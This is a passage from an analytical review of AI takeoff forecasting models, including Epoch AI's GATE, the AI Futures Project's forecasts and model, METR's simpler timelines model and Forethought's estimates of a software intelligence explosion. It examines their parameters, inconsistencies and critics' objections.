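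Epoch AI also gives conflicting values in different parts of *GATE*:

- The default λ for software is 0.0625 in the table and 0.14 in the text. The table's permitted range starts at 0.14, so Epoch AI probably swapped the two numbers.
- The software ceiling is 10^4 in the table and 10^5 in the text.
- The FLOP gap fraction is 0.55 in the table and 0.52 in a heading, although the calculation under that heading gives about 0.55.

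Epoch AI's calculated value of θ for software settles the first conflict. The value is 0.0307, which follows from λ = 0.14, whereas λ = 0.0625 would have given about 0.17. On the other two conflicts, Epoch AI's online documentation agrees with the table, listing a ceiling of 10^4 and a gap fraction of 55%. The documentation also lists returns to software research of 1.25, but the paper's λ and φ imply about 0.44.

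### What the simulations show

When Epoch AI announced *GATE*, it reported that the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research. In the model, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent rate of about 3% a year as automation spreads. At the top of that range, world output would double roughly every 18 months. The gains arrive over about a decade, and growth speeds up most when AI can already do a large share of tasks.

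That decade is the closest thing in the announcement to a takeoff duration. Epoch AI does not say what share of tasks AI can do at the start or end of the decade, so it can't be compared directly with Davidson's five years for going from 20% to 100%.

At the default settings, the planner immediately invests 20% of world output in AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI estimates that actual spending on computing hardware in 2024 was about $200 billion. The planner invests so heavily before AI produces much of value because the eventual rewards of automating everything are very large. Epoch AI calls the prediction unrealistic and attributes it to the assumption that AI can replace people at every task without robots or other equipment.

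The planner also counts the benefit of research to everyone, whereas a company that pays for research captures only part of that benefit because competitors learn from it too. Epoch AI warns that this could make AI progress in the model substantially too fast. Users can switch on a correction that makes the planner underestimate what research achieves, by a factor of 8 by default.

Epoch AI presents GATE's results as what would follow from a given set of assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers. It expects the model to perform poorly near and after full automation. Once AI can do every task, the model's planner stops training AI, because a larger training run would not automate anything more. GATE therefore can't estimate how long AI would take to go from matching people to far surpassing them.

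Technical limits on very large training runs could also change GATE's results. Epoch AI cites research by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that the time needed to move data could severely restrict runs above a threshold somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. GATE doesn't include this limit. Even with software at its default ceiling, a run of 10^36.5 effective FLOP takes 10^32.5 actual FLOP. Using as much compute to run the trained AI as GATE allows would reduce this to 10^30, which is still within the range where the limit could begin.

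### Greenblatt's and Golub's reviews

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found GATE's takeoff much too slow. The website offers parameter presets, including one with 95th-percentile values. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he wrote that the takeoff this preset produced was much less aggressive than his own median, and that he could not tell which parameters were responsible.

Greenblatt thought GATE made one improvement on earlier models, in how it represents AI earning money that pays for more chip factories. He mainly objected that its assumptions effectively ignored AI that works faster or better than people. Such AI might transform research or find much quicker ways to build chip factories. He also pointed out that the model sets aside no computing power for experiments, although he believed research was using more of it than training or useful inference.

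His objection about research looks right. A user can raise λ so that money buys faster progress, but no setting makes research cheaper as AI takes it over. The adjustment costs have the same weakness, because their exponent and timescale stay fixed however capable AI becomes. Using dollars makes the model simpler, as Epoch AI argues, but that doesn't fix either problem.

Another of Greenblatt's concerns was that he could not see how GATE handles falling returns as software nears its limits, but the paper explains this. Epoch AI multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of the distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in orders of magnitude. If the ceiling is a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency, software that has become 100 times more efficient improves half as fast as it would without a ceiling.

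The model's structure may not fully explain why Greenblatt expected a faster takeoff. He spent about three hours on the review, skimmed some sections and had trouble with the website, so he could have missed an important parameter. Epoch AI says that the AGI training requirement, the FLOP gap fraction and the returns to research usually matter most, and that it plans to publish an analysis of how sensitive the results are to each.

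The economist Ben Golub was more favourable, and recommended the paper for an economics journal in a review that Epoch AI published. He praised the model for separating hardware progress, which improves only new chips, from software progress, which improves all chips. To his knowledge, no earlier macroeconomic model had included this distinction. He also liked that the model includes two constraints on AI that he thought technology leaders often overlook: human work and physical limits.

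Golub's main concern was that GATE holds ρ constant. AI that does routine work may at first make experienced workers more valuable, then later replace or supervise them. He thought that even GATE's qualitative predictions might fail if ρ changed over time or differed across the economy. This is a serious problem because GATE's developers trust those predictions more than its numerical ones.

Golub also asked Epoch AI to justify its formulas, especially the one for capital adjustment costs, and to study how taxes and subsidies would change the planner's path. Epoch AI's optional correction assumes that real companies do too little AI research. Golub doubted this, because companies racing for a monopoly may overspend and because other people bear some of the risks AI creates.

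## The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts the later part of takeoff, which GATE doesn't cover. In its forecasts, takeoff starts when AI can do all the programming at a leading AI company, and ends at superintelligence.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published a set of estimates with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. In December 2025 it replaced those estimates with a simulation, the AI Futures Model, whose median takeoff is slower.

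### The April 2025 forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divided takeoff into three intervals between four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but 30 times faster. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all AI research, including the choice of experiments.
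- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the company's best researcher than the best is above the median, by a factor of two.
- Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professional at every cognitive task.

For each interval, the AI Futures Project estimated how long people would need to cross it without help from AI and with no additional computing power for training. It then divided that time by the AI research progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software improves with AI's help than without it. It assumed, as in the scenario, that the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027.

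| Milestone | Median date | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% range) | Median calendar time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years |
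| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | | |

The forecast therefore fits about 118 years of human research into roughly one year.

In the interval from coder to researcher, the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland made it grow exponentially with progress, so when a fraction p of the gap is behind, the multiplier is 5 · 5^p. The four years of human work then take

4 · ∫₀¹ dp / (5 · 5^p) ≈ 0.40 years

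That is just under five months. It would be almost ten months with a constant multiplier of 5, and about two months with a constant multiplier of 25. The 15% chance that there is no gap to cross lowers the median to about four months, which gives July 2027.

The four-year estimate combines several guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher, because people have often misjudged which skills AI will find hard. Otherwise, it might lack skills that engineers could teach it in about two years with new training environments. If those skills also took much more computation to train, or if closing the gap between coder and researcher required new science, they expected it to take about five years.

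They calculated the 19 years from diminishing returns. They assumed that by the time AI matched a company's median researcher, the field would have done about ten years' worth of research at the 2025 rate. They guessed that people would need five more years to bring AI up to the best researcher, which makes cumulative research 1.5 times as large. The gap between the best researcher and the superintelligent researcher is twice as wide as the gap between the median and the best, so cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more. That takes it from 15 years' worth to about 34, a difference of 19 years. If they had guessed ten years instead of five, the same calculation would have given 60 years.

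### Where the multipliers came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland reasoned that superhuman coders would speed up coding about a hundredfold, but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run. They listed ways faster coding could help a company use its chips better. The company could concentrate its chips on one project at a time (a speed-up of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste fewer runs on bugs (1.2 to 2) and test more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). They reduced the combined speed-up by up to 20% because identical copies of the AI might share blind spots. Their combined estimate was a speed-up of 5.8 times, and they settled on 5.

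The same technique gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman researcher. They thought that was too high and tried two other methods.

One method started with human researchers who work 30 times as fast and so have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of their own time. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that having a tenth of the computing power would reduce their speed to 60% of normal. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at frontier companies, whose work needs more computation, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, then roughly halved the result for lost diversity, which gave 26.

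The other method used interviews with five current or former employees of frontier AI companies. On average, they estimated that AI would progress about five times as fast if 30 AI copies of each colleague worked at 30 times human speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this, because software accounts for only about half of AI progress, then multiplied by 2.5 for quality, which gave 24.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely, but both include the same factor of 2.5. That factor comes from a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company whose researchers were all as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one whose researchers were all at the median. Better choice of experiments alone accounted for a factor of 3.25. They squared the 3.25 to get the roughly tenfold jump from 25 to 250,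 then scaled the result to get the jump to 2,000. Every multiplier above 5 therefore depends on this survey.

The AI Futures Project's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. That range is too narrow because the simulation treated the multipliers as certain, a limitation the project acknowledges. Halving all the multipliers would double every interval. The project also consulted professional forecasters at FutureSearch, who expected somewhat slower progress, with a median of 0.55 years from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher and one year from there to superintelligent researcher.

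### Three stages in one simulation

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the separate guesses for each interval with equations that run continuously from the present. It follows the company with the most advanced AI through three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. The stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI for which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
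2. AI acquires research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete.
3. AI improves itself without human help, until it becomes superintelligent and eventually approaches the limits of intelligence.

In the first stage, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute rises. A CES function with ρ = −2 combines human and AI labour across the tasks, so tasks that only people can do limit total coding labour more than they would with Davidson's ρ = −0.5. If AI supplies unlimited labour on half the tasks and all human coders work on the rest, coding labour rises only 2.8-fold. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 32-fold. The model then takes roughly the square root of coding labour, because a hundred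 programmers working side by side accomplish far less than one working a hundred times as fast. This reduces the 32-fold gain to about 5.6-fold.

Another CES function combines coding labour with experiment compute to give experiment throughput, X:

X = (a · C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − a) · L^(0.5ρ))^(1/ρ)

C is experiment compute, L is coding labour and a is the weight on compute. The median value of ρ is −0.155, slightly below the Cobb-Douglas value of 0, so throughput has a ceiling however much coding labour the company has. The project is very unsure how high that ceiling is, because it depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Its 90% range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201.

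Research taste T multiplies throughput, and the product drives software efficiency:

growth rate of S = S^(−φ) · T · X

Experiment compute therefore does not limit the gains from better taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland had argued this in 2025, in reply to the objection that the slowest task would limit the whole research process. If an AI chooses experiments that are ten times as valuable, they wrote, research goes ten times as fast even if coding and computing power stay the same. They thought taste could improve to at least a thousand times the best human's, since it would be a coincidence if the best person alive were near the limit.

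### How taste grows and when it feeds on itself

The model measures taste relative to a company's median researcher. In Lifland's December settings, a top researcher, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median's taste, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI's taste, in standard deviations, rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. AI replaces the human researchers whose taste it exceeds, and the company's taste is the average across the remaining humans and the AIs.

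Suppose that AI does all the research, and that coding labour and computing power stay fixed. If each doubling of software efficiency produces m doublings of taste, m replaces λ in the basic law of motion, so progress accelerates if m is greater than φ. The project calls this a taste-only singularity.

Lifland's median settings give m = 0.248 and φ = 0.315, so r (here m/φ) is 0.79 and each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the one before. Because the inputs are uncertain, successive doublings get faster in 38% of his simulations. In the others, the company may still reach superintelligence quickly, because its supply of chips keeps growing and better coding helps a little.

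### From time horizons to the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project extrapolates a benchmark from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, whereas Davidson and Epoch AI based the compute needed for full automation on the human brain. METR measures the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The model uses the length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time.

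The project first simulates progress without help from AI to link each past time horizon to a level of effective compute. It then extends that relationship to estimate the effective compute at which the time horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. That value sets the point on the S-shaped curve where AI can do all coding tasks. The curve's present-day point is set using an estimate of how much AI already speeds up coding.

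Lifland's requirement in the December model was about 130 years of human work, and Kokotajlo's was three years. The difference is 5.4 doublings, or two and a half years at a steady 5.5 months per doubling. Both requirements are far longer than the longest tasks in the tests, which take around 16 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, 130 years is 14 doublings from 16 hours.

The median settings also assume that each doubling of the time horizon takes less additional effective compute than the last. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the time horizon must become infinite at some finite date. If the first doubling took 5.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, that would happen after 55 months. If Kokotajlo assumed steady doublings and kept his other settings, his forecast for the Automated Coder would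 be five years later, in 2034.

### Settings and results

| Setting | Value | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 5.5 months in December 2025; 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland) from April 2026 | Date of the Automated Coder |
| Time horizon required for an Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: 3 years, then 1 from April 2026. Lifland: about 130 years | Date of the Automated Coder |
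| Research taste slope, in the model's units | Kokotajlo: 3. Lifland: 2.1, then 2.3 from August 2026 | Takeoff duration |
| Top researcher's taste as a multiple of the median's | Kokotajlo: 4. Lifland: 3.7, then 4 from August 2026 | Takeoff duration |
| φ | 0.315 (Lifland) | Whether taste alone can sustain acceleration |
| ρ between coding tasks | −2 | Gain from partly automated coding |
| ρ between coding labour and experiment compute | −0.155 | Gain from fully automated coding |

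The research taste slope sets how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, and takeoff duration is especially sensitive to it. Kokotajlo uses a higher value for the slope, which is one reason he expects a faster takeoff.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, model median, December 2025 | 2029 | Late 2030 |
| Automated Coder, own median, December 2025 | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
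| Automated Coder, own median, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder to superintelligence, own median, December 2025 | 1.5 years | 2 years |

With Lifland's settings, the model's median takeoff was about five years, while he expected two. The model gave a 26% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year and a 43% chance of one shorter than three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thought companies with abundant AI labour would switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

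These are large adjustments to make by judgement. Kokotajlo made similar adjustments and said he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates. He thought the question of how to model takeoff at all mattered more than the evidence for particular parameter settings.

### What changed between the two methods

The April 2025 forecast implied that each doubling of the research speed-up would take about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. In the new model, with taste as the only source of improvement, the median is 1.2 times. The sixth doubling would therefore take about one-sixth as long as the first under the old figure and two and a half times as long under the new one. In only 17% of the new simulations do doubling times shrink at least as fast as in the old median.

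The AI Futures Project attributes most of this difference to how quickly AI improves at research taste. The 2025 forecast had no direct estimate of that rate. For the new model, the project looked at how long AI had taken to move through the range of human performance on other measures. That is better evidence than an intuition about how many years the research would take humans alone, although none of the measures was of research taste.

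Another change works in the opposite direction. The old forecast held training compute fixed, so a simulation in which software progress stalled might not reach superintelligence this century. The new model adds chips over time, which makes very slow takeoffs less common. It still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median.

The start of takeoff, when the superhuman coder arrives, also moved from January 2027 to December 2031 at Lifland's median settings. About two of those five years come from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old timelines model assumed that a lasting doubling of research speed would double software growth forever, without diminishing returns, and a bug exaggerated the help from early AI. Slower growth in chips and staff, the addition of experiment compute, and revised settings each account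 for about a year.

The project says that these modelling improvements changed its views more than new evidence did. Correcting one formula moved the forecast by years, so the spread of results from any single version understates the uncertainty.

### The 2026 updates

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved the forecast dates earlier again. METR had revised its measurements, and new systems such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast growth in time horizons seen since 2024. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier.

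In August 2026, the AI Futures Project stopped relying on time horizons alone to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, because nobody knows what time horizon one would need. It added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the project gives the most weight, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

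A simplified version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a forecast of spring 2028. His starting value was a judgement based on measurements and employee surveys, which disagree widely with each other.

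All three methods gave similar dates, which made the authors somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same people chose the settings for each method and the full versions share assumptions about compute growth and software research. The authors concede that they may have unconsciously favoured settings that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before he chose his uplift settings.

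The August version also predicts a somewhat slower takeoff. Earlier versions let a company benefit from a software discovery without waiting to train a new model with it. The new version simulates the training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland's higher estimates for research taste have the opposite effect. He raised them because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, whose preliminary results put Anthropic's Opus 5 level with human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

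Brendan Halstead, who helped build the model, published his own forecast for the first time in August. He thought the model was missing reasons for takeoff to be faster and reasons for it to be slower. To represent AI's effect on chip production, he capped the length of takeoff in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case the model omits AI research steps that cannot run in parallel.

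The project clarified that all its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a government slowdown would not prove them wrong. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the project recommends but does not predict, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa built a version with eight for METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026. He wanted a model that was easier to understand and didn't depend on time horizons. In the AI Futures Model, changing how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

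Kwa's model has two equations:

growth rate of S = S^(−φ) · (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ

f/(1 − f) = (C · S / E)^v

L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. As in Davidson's model, people move to the tasks that remain, which gives the factor 1/(1 − f). E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly further gains automate the rest. The exponents α and ζ give the returns to labour and to computing power.

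Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold. Together, the two growth rates make effective compute grow 13-fold a year. In the middle of his range for v, effective compute has to grow about 17-fold to take automation from 50% to 73%. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, automation would reach 99% in autumn 2031. It reaches that level later in the simulations, because computing power grows more slowly after 2029 and software becomes harder to improve.

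METR gives the median date for more than 99% automation as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. Most simulations have at least a thousandfold gain in software efficiency and 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. The date depends most on the speed of automation, v, and the difficulty of further software progress, φ.

Kwa deliberately made conservative assumptions. He assumed that AI never automates the last task, that abundant labour on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another, and that no trend towards infinite time horizons speeds up progress. He also left out AI's effect on the wider economy and did not model research taste as a separate skill. His model therefore predicts when AI will automate research, but not how long takeoff lasts after that. He warns that takeoff could be faster than his model suggests if superhuman taste makes research much more efficient.

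Kwa simplified his model by using a Cobb-Douglas function for labour and computing power, which brings the date forward. This function allows unlimited progress if computing power grows without limit while labour stays the same. Lifland had avoided it because he found this implausible. Kwa was less concerned, arguing that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he simulates, which is too little for the choice of function to matter much.

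Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That claim is too strong for the evidence, since he spent about 15 hours on the work and based his parameter values partly on other forecasts, including the one he was simplifying. His result does show that a model can predict a date in the early 2030s without the more elaborate parts of the AI Futures Model.

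### Objections to research taste and extreme values

Kwa had earlier discussed the full model with its developers and raised several objections. He doubted that taste would keep multiplying far beyond the human range. If taste improved 3.7-fold with every three standard deviations, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as good, and he did not know whether that was possible.

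The developers replied that the model slows the growth of taste as it approaches a limit, and that exponential growth is a good approximation near the human range. They cited a survey of 12 people, whose answers implied that a standard deviation is worth about as much between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The survey supports the formula for human researchers, but the third stage depends on values far above any the respondents had seen.

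Kwa also thought that a simple average understates how much the best researchers contribute, because they set the direction for everyone else. The developers agreed that the average was a weakness and had planned to replace it before publication, but they ran out of time.

Kwa objected to applying the CES function for experiments to enormous amounts of AI labour. The project had set the function's parameters by asking what would happen if human researchers had much more or less computing power, or unlimited help with coding. Kwa argued that a superhuman researcher might find ways to run the same experiments with less computation, or that thousands of AIs might coordinate better than thousands of people. The developers accepted that AI and human labour should ideally have different penalties for working in parallel, but gave no reason to expect the formula to hold at such extremes. If Kwa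 is right, the model's limit on what coding labour can achieve is too low.

Another commenter questioned whether taste could improve independently of experiments. On this view, researchers acquire taste by seeing what works, and those lessons become less useful as the field moves on. An AI could start with textbooks and expert interviews but would then need a steady supply of new results. If so, experiment compute limits taste as well as throughput, and taste in the model should not grow with effective compute alone.

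## Forethought's models of software progress alone

In the AI Futures Model, the leading company keeps gaining chips throughout takeoff. The research group Forethought instead holds computing power constant to estimate how far and how fast AI could improve through better software alone. Software here means everything except computing power, including algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the programs that let an AI system use tools.

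Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that AI progress might accelerate without any more chips. They were replying to sceptics of an intelligence explosion, who often argue that AI can't speed up chip production enough to sustain one. Their argument starts from AI that can do every task in AI research, which they call ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"). Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained ASARA could use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. They estimated that this number was probably in the hundreds of thousands for the AI systems of early 2025, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. The first ASARA might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of a human expert's. In that case, ten million copies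 would do the work of only a few thousand experts, until better software reduced the computation needed.

Whether progress then speeds up depends on r, the returns to research. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which research consists of writing papers. Progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as many papers as the previous one, because after each doubling the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

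Forethought estimated from past progress that r was between 1 and 4, then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because a fixed supply of computing power would limit experiments. It concluded that an explosion was reasonably likely but far from certain. Even without one, progress could be fast for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in the first year.

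Another possible obstacle is the months it takes to train each new model. Eth and Davidson suggest that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for building a more capable model. They expect retraining to delay an explosion but not to prevent it.

### Davidson and Houlden's scenario

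In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the size of the explosion. In their scenario, an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so the amount of thinking that goes into research rises 900-fold. Computing power stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to understand the results, check that the AI is safe or assess legal risks.

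The figure of 900 is partly a choice about when the simulation should begin. If it began with only a tenfold increase in labour, the explosion would start slowly and leaving out new chips would matter more, while if it began with a 100,000-fold increase, much of the explosion would already have happened. To check that 900 was plausible, Davidson and Houlden assumed that a company with 1,000 researchers had chips that could perform 10^21 FLOP a second, and that AI would need as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 FLOP a second. The chips could then do the work of a million people, or about 1,000 for each researcher.

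### The doubling-time rule

Davidson and Houlden's law of motion combines research labour L and experiment compute C in a Cobb-Douglas function:

growth rate of S = constant · S^(−φ) · (L^α · C^(1−α))^λ

The exponent α is the weight on labour. Once AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to software efficiency S. C stays constant, so the growth rate scales as S^(λα−φ). This leads to a simple rule for how long each doubling of software takes:

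next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p is λα and r is λα/φ. Both are lower than they would be if labour were the only input.

If a company suddenly doubles its number of researchers, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 2^p. Davidson and Houlden set p to 0.3, which would make progress about 23% faster. They got 0.3 by multiplying a λ of 0.6, for which they knew of no good evidence, by an assumed α of 0.5.

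At p = 0.3, each doubling takes 3% less time than the last if r is 1.2, 14% less if r is 3.6, and 37% more if r is 0.4. Eth and Davidson left out the penalty for working in parallel, which amounts to setting p to 1, so their doubling times change much more sharply. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last in their example, but only 9% longer at p = 0.3.

The simulation also subtracts a fixed amount from r after each doubling of software, chosen so that r reaches zero at the software ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings to the ceiling, and progress then slows. If r starts at 3.6, progress keeps accelerating for 72% of the doublings.

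| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 | Surveys and a simple economic model |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Past progress in computer vision, with several adjustments |
| Software improvement left | 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs | Comparison with human learning, plus guesses |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Judgement |

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden treat each OOM of remaining improvement as one year of AI progress. The Monte Carlo simulation samples the number of remaining OOMs uniformly from its range and the other inputs log-uniformly, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

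To turn the rule into calendar time, they needed the recent pace of software progress. They started with Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, and shortened this to six months to include improvements made after the main training run. They then halved it to three because more efficient training also allows more capable AI, which they considered more valuable than extra copies. With an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days.

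### Why estimates of the initial speed-up differ

Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speed-up in several ways:

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Interviews, overall estimate | 10 |
| Interviews, separate estimates for each source of gain | 28 |
| Poll on how much less computing power would slow a researcher | 21 |
| AI Futures Project's list of gains from AI labour | 5 for a superhuman coder, 417 for a superhuman AI researcher |
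| Cobb-Douglas calculation | 15 |

The interviews come from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). They were held in March 2024 and appear to be the ones Kokotajlo and Lifland used for one of their multipliers. The most cautious of the five interviewees expected three years of ordinary progress to take two years, and the most optimistic expected 60 years of progress to take three. Davidson and Houlden doubled the average fivefold speed-up to get a figure for software alone, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did.

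The interviewees' estimates of separate gains don't fit their overall estimates well. One expected a speed-up of 2 to 5 from experiments without bugs, 2 to 4 from better design, 10 from smaller experiments, and 10 to 100 from better use of people and chips. The lowest of these multiply to 400, but that person put the overall speed-up at 20. Another gave four gains between 5% and 20%, which multiply to about 1.5, but expected three years of progress in one year, a speed-up of 3. The separate gains probably overlap in the first case and leave something out in the second. With only five interviewees, one extreme answer can also move the average a lot.

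The interview questions don't isolate the *initial* speed-up, either, because they covered periods of several years, over which progress might accelerate or slow down. One researcher thought the next three years' worth of progress would come ten times as fast, but ten years' worth only about three times as fast. Another expected the speed-up to grow over the longer period. The interviewers also said that computing power would keep growing and that the AI copies would have extra chips to run on, whereas Davidson and Houlden's scenario keeps computing power constant. This difference could matter, since most interviewees named the time and computing power needed for experiments as the main limit.

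The other sources differ mainly in what kind of AI they describe. A superhuman coder may be worse than an average researcher at choosing experiments, while a superhuman AI researcher matches the best human. This difference accounts for much of the gap between 5 and 417. The poll figure of 21 matches the scenario more closely, because Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated it for 30 times as many researchers working at 30 times the speed, before they added a factor for quality.

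In the Cobb-Douglas calculation, the effect of the 900-fold increase in labour depends on how much comes from more researchers and how much from faster thinking. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8 times. Having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up by 30^0.5, or 5.5 times, because faster thinking doesn't make researchers get in one another's way. Together, the two effects make progress 15 times as fast. The same formula would give about 8 times if the whole increase came from extra researchers, and 30 times if it all came from faster thinking.

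Davidson and Houlden also cite a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland about a company with 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. The argument is that anyone who expects AI progress to be far slower at such a company should expect it to be far faster at one with 30 times more researchers, each thinking 30 times faster. But if experiments are the bottleneck, removing researchers could slow progress much more than adding them would speed it up.

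Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, lower than nearly all of these estimates. They wanted to be cautious, and they expected weaker AI systems to find many of the easier improvements before full automation.

### How much progress fits into a year

Davidson and Houlden report how much AI progress fits into a given time, measured in years of progress at the 2020 to 2024 pace, rather than how long takeoff lasts between two fixed levels of capability. They attribute half of the progress from 2020 to 2024 to software and half to growing computing power. In their scenario computing power doesn't grow, so all progress has to come from software. Three years of overall progress in one year therefore requires six years of software progress.

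Forethought puts the chance of at least three years of progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of at least ten at about 20%. A simple calculation explains these figures, assuming that software progress keeps its initial speed and has no ceiling. To deliver three years of overall progress in one year, software progress would have to be six times as fast as before, and 60% of the speed-ups in the model's range are at least that large.

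| Outcome | Davidson and Houlden's result | Result if the initial speed never changed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same with and without the feedback loop, because simulations that accelerate roughly balance those that slow down. These results depend mostly on the initial speed-up. If Davidson and Houlden had centred the initial speed-up on the Cobb-Douglas figure of 15 and kept the same relative spread, the constant-speed calculation would give an 83% chance of three years of progress in one year and a 40% chance of ten. The feedback loop matters much more for the four-month results, which require a period of very fast progress.

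At the median settings, software progress peaks at almost 11 times its recent pace, and the first year brings about 4.4 years of overall progress. These figures assume that the ceiling is 11 years of overall progress away, which is 88 doublings of software at the pace Davidson and Houlden assume.

The paper describes a different conversion, of four doublings for each year of progress. Under that conversion, even the highest ceiling would be only 64 doublings away, equivalent to eight years of overall progress, so no simulation could reach ten years. The reported 18% must come from a more distant ceiling than the paper describes, perhaps because the simulation counts each doubling of effective compute as two doublings of software.

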